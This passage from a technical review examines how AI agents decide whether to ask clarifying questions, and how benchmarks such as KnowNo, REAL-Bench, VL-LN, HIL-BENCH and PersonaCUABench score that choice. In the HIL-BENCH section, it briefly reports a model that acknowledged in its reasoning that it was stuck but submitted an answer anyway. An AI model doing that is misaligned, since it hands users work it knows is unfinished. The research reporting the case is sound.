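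Averaging over many tasks corrects much of this, because failed guesses score zero. If there are four cups, guessing averages about 0.08, well below 0.25. Guessing scores higher on average only if it is right more than three-quarters of the time. An agent that is right that often may have good reason not to ask, such as having seen the same person use the green cup every morning. Yet if it fetches the green cup without asking, it still scores only 0.33, the same as an agent that made a lucky guess.

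The score also implies, oddly, that each needless question annoys the user less than the one before. The first halves the score, from 1 to 0.5, while the fourth lowers it only from 0.25 to 0.2. Fong and colleagues' drivers reacted in the opposite way. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) weights its success rate by a penalty for the questions asked, which can differ by type of question.

These choices affect how agents rank. On the unseen tasks, GPT-4o with a complete written description but no worked examples succeeded 47.3% of the time and had an efficiency score of 37.4%. With examples, it succeeded 94.7% of the time but had a lower efficiency score, 35.6%. Few users would prefer the version that fails about half the time. One of the published scores also does not seem to fit the formula. If every task needs at least one question, an agent that never asks can earn at most 0.5 per success, so a success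 rate of 33.7% should give no more than about 17%, but the table reports 25.7%. Some tasks may have needed no question, or the researchers may have calculated the score differently. Success and the number of questions are easier to interpret when reported separately.

### Questions that separate the candidates

The number of questions also doesn't measure how much work the user does to answer them. In *ProCompNav*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared ways of asking questions on CoIN-Bench, where a simulated robot looks for one object among similar ones. In their example, the user wants a particular cabinet. The robot finds a cabinet, asks an open question about the target's surroundings, and learns that the target is in a white-toned bathroom. This is true of the target but also fits the cabinet in front of the robot, so the robot stops at the wrong one.

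Their own method normally waits until the robot has found five candidates. It picks the two most similar, looks for a feature that they share and the others lack, and asks the user whether the target has it. Each answer removes the candidates that do not fit. On the main set of familiar object types, this method succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 10.5% when the robot asked open questions about each candidate as it found them. Asking open questions about a whole pool of candidates succeeded 17.5% of the time, but the simulated user's answers took about 460 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, compared with about four for the yes/no method. Participants in two user studies also preferred the yes/no questions, and preferred them grouped together rather than scattered through the search.

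### When the user does not know the choices

In Ask-to-Act, the user has a particular object in mind from the start, but someone who asks for a snack from the dining table may first need to hear what is there. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes this situation in a benchmark called REAL-Bench. A language model plays the user. It begins with a vague request, receives a record of what the robot has seen and done, and answers according to a set of preferences. In one example, the robot reports finding some bread and two different doughnuts, and the user chooses the white doughnut.

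REAL-Bench has 241 tasks in a simulated home that was not in the training data. In 65 of them, the request is deliberately ambiguous. The rest test whether the robot can follow detailed descriptions to tell apart similar objects and furniture, or whether it can open and close things. The robot has the furniture's locations but must find smaller objects with its camera.

Mi and colleagues first trained a small vision-language model on demonstrations into which another model had inserted questions and answers. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for asking within a limit of at most three questions. The agent completed 56.9% of the ambiguous tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the commercial models they tested, completed 53.8% without special training. The difference is only two of the 65 tasks (37 successes against 35), and Gemini did better in each of the other three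 groups of tasks.

The evidence that reinforcement learning taught the agent to ask well is also limited. Success on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36.9% to about 57% after this stage. But when the researchers ran a second round of imitation training instead, success rose to 50.8%, so much of the gain may have come from additional training of any kind. They did not test an agent that was unable to ask, so it is unknown how much the questions contributed. They also examined 100 attempts by hand and found that 25 of the 53 failures came from confusing one object with another.

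The commercial models in this test date from 2025 or earlier. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *EmbodiedExploreGym* on 307 longer tasks, some with vague instructions and conversations with scripted characters. Gemini 4 Argon completed 67.43% of them. But few of those tasks depend mainly on working out which object somebody means, so the result does not indicate how current models would do on REAL-Bench.

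Mi and colleagues also ran their agent on a physical robot with two arms, which succeeded in 78.3% of 60 attempts and asked a person 0.72 questions per attempt on average. It succeeded in all the tasks that involved picking out described objects and in 80% of those that involved opening or closing furniture, but in only 55% of those with ambiguous requests.

It also asked the fewest questions when requests were ambiguous, averaging 0.55 per request, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 in the other two groups. It therefore asked nothing in at least 45% of the ambiguous attempts, which were designed to require a question. Mi and colleagues list missing questions among the causes of failure, along with faulty arm movements and running out of time.

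### When learning to move erases the ability to ask

REAL's physical robot uses one model to decide and ask, and another to move the arms. Combining both abilities in one trained system is harder, as *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found with a tabletop robot arm. Its instructions leave out one detail, so "Put the fruit on the plate" could refer to an apple, a peach or an orange, and "Stack the blocks together" does not say which block goes on top.

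The system has two main parts. A vision-language model called the planner processes images of the table, asks questions and writes out the completed instruction. A second network, the executor, turns the instruction and camera images into arm movements. The planner also produces signals that switch the system between talking and acting. One marks the instruction as ambiguous and keeps the arm still, another allows the arm to move, and a third marks the task as refused, for instance because the object the user wants is not there.

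Lin and colleagues first taught the planner to ask questions by training it on 1,150 artificial dialogues. They then trained the system to move, using 410 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm. When they let this second stage change the planner, even in part, the planner lost all ability to resolve ambiguous instructions, and the robot failed every task in that comparison. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network stores its abilities in shared numerical settings, so adjusting them to predict arm movements can overwrite earlier abilities. The demonstrations came with complete instructions, so the second stage gave the planner no practice in asking.

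To fix this, the researchers froze the planner after the first stage. During movement training, they updated only the executor and a small connecting network, the adapter, which uses what the camera sees to adjust the planner's representation of the instruction before the executor receives it. Connecting the frozen planner directly to the executor led to total failure. A simpler connection that averaged the planner's output also failed, because it made the instructions for "apple", "peach" and "orange" almost identical. With the planner frozen and the adapter in place, the robot succeeded in 93% of the fruit trials.

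Across 11 tasks with 20 trials each, the complete system succeeded 82.7% of the time. It did nearly as well when given the full instruction at the start, so the conversation introduced few errors. A rival system that paired a separate movement model with a planner 36 times larger succeeded 78.2% of the time. The difference is about ten trials out of 220, too small a gap to show that the integrated design is better, but that design achieved a similar result with a much smaller planner.

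In each of these trials, the instruction had only two or three possible meanings, and the training dialogues covered the same types of task. The trials show that freezing can preserve a narrow skill in asking, but not how well the robot would question someone about an unfamiliar job. The same forgetting could also happen in any robot whose makers continue to train it after it has learned to ask. A test with only complete instructions would not reveal the loss.

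### Finding one particular chair in a house

In Lin and colleagues' tabletop task, all the candidates are usually in view, but in a house the robot may have to go through several rooms before it learns that there is more than one candidate. In a navigation task called Interactive Instance Goal Navigation, the robot must both search for an object and find out which one the user means. It receives an instruction such as "Search for the chair" and must stop beside one particular chair. In ordinary object search, any chair will do, and in instance navigation, the instruction already contains a full description. Real requests can be as vague as the first, as detailed as the second, or anywhere in between. *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (2026) gives examples for a similar task that range from "the bed" to "the unmade bed near the open window".

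Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *VL-LN Bench*, introduced the interactive task with 41,891 training journeys and 500 test attempts. The robot can phrase its questions freely, and an oracle made of GPT-4o and a set of rules sorts them into three types:

- **Attribute questions**, such as "What color is it?", ask for a description of the target.
- **Route questions**, such as "Where should I go?", bring directions for the next four metres of the shortest path.
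- **Disambiguation questions**, such as "Is this the right computer?", get a "yes" only if the target is in the centre of the robot's view and no more than three metres away.

Attribute and disambiguation questions are clarifying questions, and route questions are information questions. Route questions can also reduce the need to identify the target, because the oracle's directions always lead to the right object. A robot can benefit from them without understanding what distinguishes the target from other chairs. Scores on this benchmark therefore combine help with identifying the target and help with reaching it.

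The table gives several agents' results on the 500 test attempts, as reported in *SAIN* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *GG-Nav* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

| Agent | Questions per attempt | Success |
|---|---|---|
| VL-LN's trained agent, no questions | 0 | 15.4% |
| VL-LN's trained agent, with questions | 1.76 | 20.2% |
| SAIN, no questions | 0 | 11.6% |
| SAIN, one attribute question | 1.00 | 20.6% |
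| SAIN, one attribute question and unlimited others | 4.58 | 25.4% |
| InternVLA-N1, adapted to the task | 1.98 | 25.4% |
| GG-Nav | 3.01 | 42.0% |

### What SAIN does with an answer

Cao and colleagues designed SAIN to store answers in its map instead of using them only to choose the next move. The agent turns a description of the target into a list of facts and checks each candidate object against it. It turns directions into a corridor on the map and gives extra weight to unexplored areas along it. If the answer to "Is this the one?" is no, it marks the object as rejected. SAIN uses existing models and needs no training on the task.

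Its first question, about the object's attributes, raised success by 9 percentage points, while the remaining 3.58 questions per attempt added 4.8 points, or about 1.3 each. Part of the 9-point gain may come from learning the object's location rather than its appearance. In Cao and colleagues' example, the robot asks what a washing machine looks like, and the oracle replies that it is a white-gray front-loading unit "in the storage room".

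Without asking questions, SAIN came within three metres of the target in 56% of attempts but succeeded in only 11.6%. It often reached the right area but did not end the search at the right object, as one would expect of an agent that lacks the information to identify its target.

Asking questions changed how the agent failed as well as how often. Without questions, the agent stopped in the wrong place without ever coming near the target in 106 of the 500 attempts. With unlimited route and disambiguation questions, this happened in 191. Cao and colleagues suggest that the agent tends to stop at any candidate that closely matches the description. In the success rate, stopping beside the wrong chair counts the same as running out of time.

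Adding up to three disambiguation questions to the attribute question lowered success from 20.6% to 17.4%, while adding up to three route questions raised it to 22.6%. With 500 attempts, differences of this size could partly be due to chance, but there is no sign here that asking for confirmation helps an agent that has not yet found plausible candidates.

### Seeing the target and missing it

VL-LN's own agent also had more trouble recognising objects than asking about them. Huang and colleagues attribute 73% of its failures to missing or misidentifying the target. Some of the same researchers later built GG-Nav, and began by analysing the adapted InternVLA-N1 agent's 373 failures. In 254 of them, the target had appeared in the robot's camera images. In 153 cases, the agent missed the target because it was visible only briefly, in images that were taken between decisions and never processed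 by the model. In another 75, the agent identified the target but stopped in the wrong place.

GG-Nav examines all the images taken since its last decision. It draws a box around every object of the right type and numbers each one, so it can tell a new chair from one it has already asked about. It then decides whether to move or to ask about a particular object.

Zhu and colleagues added these features one at a time. A version that used only the usual sample of images succeeded 20.8% of the time and asked 2.44 questions per attempt. Adding the skipped images raised success to 36.8%, with 2.79 questions, and the complete system reached 42.0%, with 3.01. Most of the improvement came with better use of the camera, while the number of questions changed little. The comparison included no version of GG-Nav without questions, so the benchmark's best result here does not show how much the questions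 contributed.

The agent also asked more questions when its memory was shorter. When GG-Nav kept the images linked to its conversations for only the last 50 decisions, it succeeded in 43.4% of attempts and asked 3.32 questions per attempt. When it kept them for 400 decisions, it succeeded in 41.0% and asked 2.74. Zhu and colleagues suggest that with a shorter memory the agent keeps less misleading material but also loses track of objects the user has already ruled out. Over 500 attempts, the shorter memory led to 12 more successes and about 290 more questions, some of which the user would already have answered.

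## Deciding when a question is worth asking

With a shorter memory, GG-Nav asked roughly 24 more questions for each additional success. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the user values a success and how much each question bothers them. An agent faces the same choice about a single question every time it could ask one.

### The value of a question

The value of a question is the expected improvement in the outcome minus the question cost:

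value = E[outcome if the agent asks] − E[outcome if it proceeds] − question cost

E means the average over everything the agent is unsure about, including what the answer will be. Asking is worthwhile if the value is positive. DialFRED's rewards apply this rule with fixed penalties for asking.

Suppose a user asks for "the cup", and the robot gives a 70% probability to the red one and 30% to the blue one. Bringing the right cup scores 1, bringing the wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.05. Bringing the red cup without asking scores 0.7 on average. Asking first scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 if the answer is reliable, so asking raises the expected score by 0.25. If the robot were already 97% sure, an answer would add only 0.03, less than the 0.05 subtracted for asking, so the question would not be worth asking.

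An informative answer has no value if it cannot affect what the agent does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for training software agents to ask questions, gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights operated by the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but cannot affect the choice, whereas asking about an arrival deadline can.

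The value of a question also depends on what the agent does with the answer. An agent that ignores the answer gains nothing, and one that misunderstands it may do worse than if it had not asked. Huang and colleagues therefore measure the value for a particular agent. They let the agent continue from the same point in a conversation several times with the question and several times without it, then subtract the average result without the question from the average result with it. The agent can still ask its own questions later, so the difference measures what asking this question now adds. A small network learns to predict these differences, and the agent asks when the prediction is above zero. With a small open model, the method had the highest average score in all ten test settings. But it requires researchers to return the user and the task to the same moment repeatedly, which is possible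 in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

### Looking, remembering and guessing

Comparing a question only with an immediate guess makes asking look better than it is, because the agent usually has other choices. It can keep searching, recall something it has already seen or heard, or make a guess it can undo.

Searching further takes time, and it helps only if the surroundings contain the answer. A robot that has three drawers left to check should probably check them if the user is asleep. If the search could take half an hour and the user is standing beside it, the robot should ask.

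A robot can sometimes recall what it needs to know instead of asking. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot guided by GPT-6 Astra explored an unfamiliar kitchen before it was given any errands. It saved images and laser scans, which the model used to build a virtual copy of the room. Later a person said, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" The medicine was out of view and the request didn't say where it was. The system used its stored images to find the right drawer, and the robot opened it and handed over the medicine without having to ask.

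Huh and colleagues present this as a demonstration and give no success rate. It shows that recall can replace an information question, but the robot had to explore first, and its stored images would have been out of date if somebody had since moved the medicine. If the drawer had held several medicines, the images would not have shown which one the person meant. The robot would then have needed a remembered answer, such as the standing preferences that Thea stores, or a new question.

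Whether to guess depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If p is the probability that the guess is right, L is the loss from a wrong guess and c is the question cost, asking beats guessing when

(1 − p) × L > c.

This again assumes that the answer is reliable. Suppose the robot is 70% sure of the cup and a mistake only means a second trip, which the user rates as a loss of 0.1. The expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, less than the 0.05 for asking, so the robot should bring the red cup. If the robot is about to shred a document and the loss from a mistake would be 5, the expected loss is 0.15 even when it is 97% sure, so it should ask. L has to include the user's effort in noticing and correcting the mistake, since making a correction also interrupts the user. The calculation doesn't apply where a rule reserves the decision for a person.

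### How KnowNo sets its threshold

These calculations need a trustworthy value for p, and language models can be confident and wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo that uses a model's record on past cases to decide how far to trust its confidence. In their main example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

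1. A language model reads the instruction and a written description of what the robot sees, then lists four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses a letter, and the program records the probability it gives to each one. Comparing single letters avoids a bias that arises when some actions take more words to describe than others.
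3. The program removes every option with a probability below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from the options that remain. The person stops the robot if the right option is not among them.

DialFRED's confusion rule used a threshold that the researchers picked. KnowNo calculates its threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's past errors into a limit on how often it will miss the right answer. It requires a set of calibration cases, which are past situations where people have marked the correct option. Each case gets a score:

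score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct option

A high score means that the model gave the correct option little probability. With N cases and a tolerated error rate of ε, the program sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

With 19 cases and an error rate of 10%, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the program takes the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Suppose the model gives the four actions in a new situation probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and gives E a probability of 0. The program keeps two options, so the robot asks. If the probabilities were 0.85, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02 instead, the program would keep only one and the robot would act.

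The method works if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones. When all 20 scores are ranked, the new score, which the robot cannot see, is then equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest old score, in which case the robot keeps the correct option.

This reasoning holds even when the model is poor. A poor model produces high scores on the calibration cases, which lowers the probability an option needs to be kept, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E, the robot needed help on 86% of kitchen tasks, up from 67%. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, above the 85% target.

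For tasks with several steps, each past task's score is based on the step where the model gave the correct action the lowest probability. The threshold set from these scores limits the error rate for the whole plan rather than for each step.

### What the guarantee covers

In the example with 19 cases, the method is guaranteed to keep the correct option at least 90% of the time, averaged over possible calibration sets and new situations. A particular set of 19 may be unrepresentative, and the theory implies roughly an 8% chance of drawing one that gives a true rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold so that their target would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. Marking the correct options took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

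The guarantee is also an average over situations. If nine requests in ten are easy and the robot always gets them right, it can reach a 90% success rate while failing every hard one. The guarantee counts all errors equally, although putting the metal bowl in the microwave could start a fire and is much worse than bringing the wrong fruit.

A surviving option leads to a completed task only if several other conditions hold. New situations must resemble the calibration cases, and the written description must include the relevant objects. The person must answer correctly, but one of Fong and colleagues' drivers answered just to stop the questions. The robot must also be able to carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen tests, it planned correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, below the 85% target, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

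KnowNo lets the user choose an acceptable error rate, which determines how many questions it asks, regardless of how busy the user is. It does not calculate the value of a question.

### How much help it saved

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduced human help by 10% to 24% compared with other ways of deciding when to ask, not with a robot that always asks. The main method they compare it with adds options from most to least probable until the total passes a set level. With a level of 90%, that method would keep three options in the example above (0.55 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.95), while KnowNo keeps two.

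The table shows results from two tests with physical robots. In one, a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's preferences, only some of which were available to the model. In the other, a mobile robot moved or threw away objects in an office kitchen. The researchers adjusted the rival method so that both methods would plan equally well.

| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
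|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, rival method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, rival method | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo reduced the rate of help by 14 percentage points, measured per step in sorting and per trial in the kitchen. It still asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so a household that makes clearer requests should get fewer questions, provided the calibration cases come from that household or a similar one.

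### Methods that build on KnowNo

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Their system samples ten possible movements from the network that controls the arm, predicts the outcome of each and uses a model to describe the outcomes in words. Another model then judges which outcome fits the request, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction removes unlikely options as before. If one movement remains, the robot performs it, and if several options remain, it asks a clarifying question. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to steer the arm and learns from the correction.

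Overconfidence is a particular problem when all the sampled movements are alike. Suppose the user says, "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and every sampled movement puts it in the right-hand hole. A model that only compares the movements will probably approve one of them. Yuan and colleagues first have the model list what the user might mean, which raises the possibility that the user is left-handed and gives some probability to "none of the above".

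In an average attempt by a physical robot arm to sort cups into bins, a person intervened for 6% of the time steps when the arm used Yuan and colleagues' system, which can ask clarifying questions. The figure was 10% when the person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot requested help whenever several copies of its control network disagreed. For a block-insertion task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues count a clarifying question as a single time step, which favours a system that asks instead of handing over the controls. But they do not count the effort of watching the robot, which their system spares the person.

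Another approach is to train the model so that fewer options remain. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) penalises a small language model during training whenever a wrong option remains alongside the correct one. With a 95% target, the model needed help with 9.7% of its steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. In unfamiliar settings, the share of steps needing help fell from 11.7% to 6%. The tests used a simple grid world with six actions and clear commands such as "pick up the yellow ball", so the robot was asking which way to turn rather than what the user wanted. Although the robot needed help with fewer than one step in ten, about half of the missions included at least one question.

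*INSIGHT* (2025) studies robots whose networks turn images and words directly into movements. It uses patterns of uncertainty in the network's successive outputs to trigger help requests, and includes conformal prediction only as a baseline. It argues that such robots need methods designed for actions that unfold over time.

### Checking the camera before asking the user

KnowNo takes the description of the room as given. A robot searching a house may also be unsure what it is looking at, and a better look may remove that uncertainty without a question. Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues (2024) built an agent, AIUTA, around this idea in *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation*. Their task, CoIN, begins with a request such as "Find the picture" in a home with about five other objects of the same type. The agent may ask the user open questions as it searches.

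When AIUTA detects a possible target, a vision-language model describes it. A language model reads the description and sends questions back to the vision-language model about missing details, such as what the picture shows. It then writes checking questions, such as "Is the wall light-blue?", which the vision-language model must answer with yes, no or "I don't know". The program measures uncertainty from the probabilities p of these three answers:

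u = −(sum of p × log p) / log 3

The result is 0 if one answer has all the probability and 1 if the three are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an uncertainty of about 0.36, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.94. The agent treats any detail that scores above 0.75 as uncertain and removes it from its description.

The language model then scores how well the cleaned description matches what the user has said so far. If the score is 7 or more, the agent takes the object to be the target and stops. If the score is below 5, it moves on without asking anything. It asks a question only when the score is in between, and it can ask at most four. For example, if the user has said that the picture's frame is white, the agent does not ask about a picture with a black frame.

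AIUTA succeeded in 7.42% of searches for object types that the rival systems had been trained on, 14.38% when the request used a different word for one of those types, and 6.67% for new types. Successful searches took fewer than two questions on average in all three groups. Without AIUTA, the same navigation system succeeded in 0.36% of searches in the first group and none in the others. That system is a weak baseline, since a random choice among six objects would be right about 17% of the time if the robot could reach them all.

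Removing parts of AIUTA gives better evidence of what each contributes. On a separate set of searches, Taioli and colleagues found:

| Version | Success | Questions per successful search |
|---|---|---|
| Without checking or skipping | 9.21% | 3.57 |
| Skipping poor matches only | 8.55% | 2.69 |
| Checking the description only | 9.87% | 4.60 |
| Both | 14.47% | 1.68 |

Checking the description did little by itself and led to more questions. Skipping poor matches saved questions but did not raise success. Together, the two steps raised success by about five percentage points and cut the number of questions by more than half, probably because the agent can safely dismiss an object only if it has described it correctly. The result supports checking before asking, but AIUTA still failed in most searches.

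### Prices by type of question

AIUTA tries to ask few questions but counts them all equally. *Ask When It Pays* assigns a penalty to each type: 0.182 for asking about the target's appearance, 0.162 for its room or region, 0.240 for a route, and 0.103 for confirming that an object is the target. It set these values by having a language model examine directions and descriptions that people had written for earlier navigation studies and rate how much each kind of clue reduced uncertainty, with more informative types getting higher penalties.

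The benchmark multiplies success by a discount that depends on the total price:

score = success × e^(−total price)

A successful search with no questions scores 1. Asking one route question and one confirmation adds a total penalty of 0.343, which lowers the score to 0.71. A failed search scores 0.

These penalties reflect how much the oracle contributed rather than how much effort an answer takes. A user can say "It's in the study" without looking up, but may have to walk over or look at a camera image to confirm that the robot has found the right laptop. The benchmark still penalizes the first answer more. Its penalties help distinguish an agent that finds its own way from one that keeps asking for directions.

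The researchers' agent, TANDEM, sees the relative penalties and how many questions it has left before each decision. Over 500 searches, it stopped within 1.5 metres of the target 35.3% of the time, asking 3.57 questions on average. Without questions it succeeded 20.0% of the time, even though it received a full description of the target at the start, so much of the benefit probably came from directions and confirmation rather than learning what the target looked like.

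With the discount, the version that asks questions scores 21.4% and the version that doesn't scores 14.2%. By the published formula, an agent that asks nothing should keep its undiscounted score of 20.0%. The drop to 14.2% matches the deduction for one appearance question and one region question, so the researchers appear to have penalized the use of the initial description. Without that penalty, asking would be ahead by only 1.4 percentage points.

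They also tested older agents with and without limits based on the prices. With the limits, an agent called GTA asked 3.44 questions per search instead of 8.25, and its success rate barely changed, from 26.7% to 26.0%, so most of its additional questions had evidently helped little. The agent from the CoIN study went from 9.06 questions to 2.61, but its success rate fell from 18.6% to 13.0%. It had stopped asking for routes, which suggests that cutting the highest-priced type of question can also remove useful help.

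*PACT* (2026), which studies robots that assist people over several days, also found that asking more questions did not reliably bring a proportional benefit. One model prompted with worked examples was highly accurate but asked the most questions. Another, prompted without examples, asked often and gained less from it. Models trained to decide when to ask achieved strong accuracy with fewer questions.

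### Evidence from software agents

Two studies of software agents test how newer models decide whether to ask, without the difficulties of moving and seeing. They are therefore evidence about the underlying models' judgement rather than about how often a household robot should ask.

*HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. The gaps were missing information, ambiguous requests and contradictory instructions. The agent could question a simulated person, who revealed the missing information only if a question addressed one of the gaps. The tasks were almost impossible without the answers.

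With all the information supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models tested. On the programming tasks, the models solved between 67% and 85% with full information, but none reached 10% when they had to ask for it. Newer models have come out since and may score higher.

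The drop partly reflects strict scoring, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of spotting each of four gaps would find all of them only 41% of the time. Trinh and colleagues therefore also measure recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that address a gap. They combine the two as

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

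On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61.2% of the gaps, and 54.3% of its questions addressed a gap, giving it an Ask-F1 of 57.5%. GPT-5.4 had the same precision but asked about only 22.7% of the gaps. Claude did not always ask when it recognised a gap. In 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Many gaps became apparent only after the work had begun. When Claude could ask questions but not inspect the database, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. A robot that asks all its questions before it starts work may likewise miss important ones. Training can improve a model's decisions about what to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for questions that addressed a gap and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database work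 also helped it ask about programming, and vice versa.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent must ask a question even if it sees no need to. The benchmark has 74 web tasks, such as planning a meal or sending a job offer, and language models play users who phrase each request in their own way. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its average completion score on these users' requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. On the 36 tasks that involved acting on a website, with the original, complete instructions, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472, equivalent to four fewer tasks.

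Li and colleagues attribute the fall on complete instructions to simulated users who responded with constraints that were not in the instructions. The scoring program still checked the original task, so an agent could lose points for doing what the user had just asked. The result on the users' own requests is stronger evidence that requiring a question does not reliably help, although it comes from one model and one way of forcing it to ask.

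The nine models in the main experiment asked 609 questions, only 24% of which concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Better questions would also have helped only to a limited extent. When an agent did worse on a user's request than on the original instruction, 59.9% of the time it had acted on what the user told it and still got something wrong. Only 17.1% of these cases came solely from requirements the user had never mentioned.

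## Who answers in the test, and how that shapes the result

Whenever an agent can ask questions, its score depends partly on who or what answers them, as with the simulated users in *PersonaCUABench*.

### Four kinds of answerer

Researchers have used four sources of answers: recorded conversations between people, oracles that fill in templates, language models with access to hidden data, and live people.

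| Answerer | What it knows | How its answers can go wrong | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human dialogue | What the speakers knew at the time | They can be mistaken or vague, and they cannot adapt to a new agent | The agent can act on a conversation between other people |
| Template oracle | The simulator data its designers selected | They are accurate and immediate, but cover only a few types of question | The agent can use reliable facts and, if it chooses the questions, pick useful ones |
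| Language model with hidden data | The task and usually the target, a map or a log | They can misread the data, add things or reveal too much, but come quickly and without irritation unless the designers ask for it | The agent can work with this model under these instructions |
| Live person | Their own wishes and part of what is in the home | They can be wrong, vague, late or annoyed | The agent can work with these people on these tasks |

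DialFRED's template oracle could withhold an answer, and REAL-Bench's simulated user can phrase its answers more freely, but in both cases the simulator can pause until the answer arrives. A robot in a real kitchen may have to wait ten minutes for an answer because its owner is in the shower.

### TEACh and the limits of a recording

In *TEACh*, Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2022) paired online workers to do chores in a simulated home. One worker, the Commander, could see the task and the remaining steps, had a map and could search for any object, but could not touch anything. The other, the Follower, could move around and handle objects but did not know the task. They could type messages to each other at any time. About three-quarters of the 4,365 sessions succeeded, and the published collection contains 3,047 successful ones. Making coffee took about eight messages on average, and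 preparing breakfast took about 28.

These sessions are the basis for three benchmarks. In Execution from Dialogue History, a model receives the messages and actions up to some point and must do what the Follower did before the next message. In Trajectory from Dialogue, it receives the whole conversation at the start and must carry out the entire session. In Two-Agent Task Completion, models play both roles and write their own messages.

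In the first results, a model adapted from ALFRED completed only 9.62% of the Execution from Dialogue History tests in new rooms and 0.17% of the Trajectory from Dialogue tests. A version that received the images but none of the messages still completed 6.44% of the first set, so the conversation seems to have helped little. For the two-agent benchmark, Padmakumar and colleagues spent about 150 hours writing rules for both roles, and the pair of programs completed 24.4% of the tasks. The Commander sent the Follower lists of actions and the screen positions to click, so the Follower did not need to ask questions.

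In the two benchmarks that use recorded conversations, the model cannot send messages. Even if it could, the recording would contain answers only to what the original Follower asked. Suppose the Follower asked where the mug was and the Commander replied, "Behind you." A new agent that asked whether the mug had to be clean would get no answer. If it stood on the other side of the kitchen and asked where the mug was, "behind you" might be false. Some messages also correct the original Follower's mistakes, which the new agent may not make.

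A recorded conversation tests whether an agent can follow dialogue, but not whether it asks questions at the right time. It also preserves how people talk when they direct a robot, so it is useful for checking whether simulated users talk like real ones.

### An oracle that also gives directions

A language model can answer new questions, but it may do much of the agent's work. *VLNVerse* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested navigation agents in detailed simulated homes and let some of them question an oracle, the language model QwenVL-3, which gave them information about the surroundings and advice on where to go. An agent that keeps a map of its journey reached its target 42.2% of the time without the oracle and 67.0% with it. An agent that keeps a written summary instead reached its target 84.6% of the time with the oracle.

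Several details suggest that much of the gain came from the advice rather than from well-chosen questions:

- The instructions already described the target. One asked the agent to go to the study and dust a light brown, rectangular decorative box on a white shelf. That leaves little to clarify about which object the user means.
- The map-keeping agent's average journey fell from 40.9 metres to 25.4 metres, as one would expect if the oracle was telling it where to go.
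- The oracle changed which agent did better. When the agents had a photograph of the target area instead of an oracle, the one with the map succeeded 42.6% of the time and the one with the summary 29.3%. With the oracle, the one with the summary led by more than 17 percentage points. The oracle may have made up for its weaker navigation.

People who were new to the homes and had no oracle reached the target 77.2% of the time, less often than the better agent did with an oracle. The comparison is rough because the people had to steer through the rooms, while the agents jumped from point to point. Still, it suggests that access to the oracle can help more than human navigation skill.

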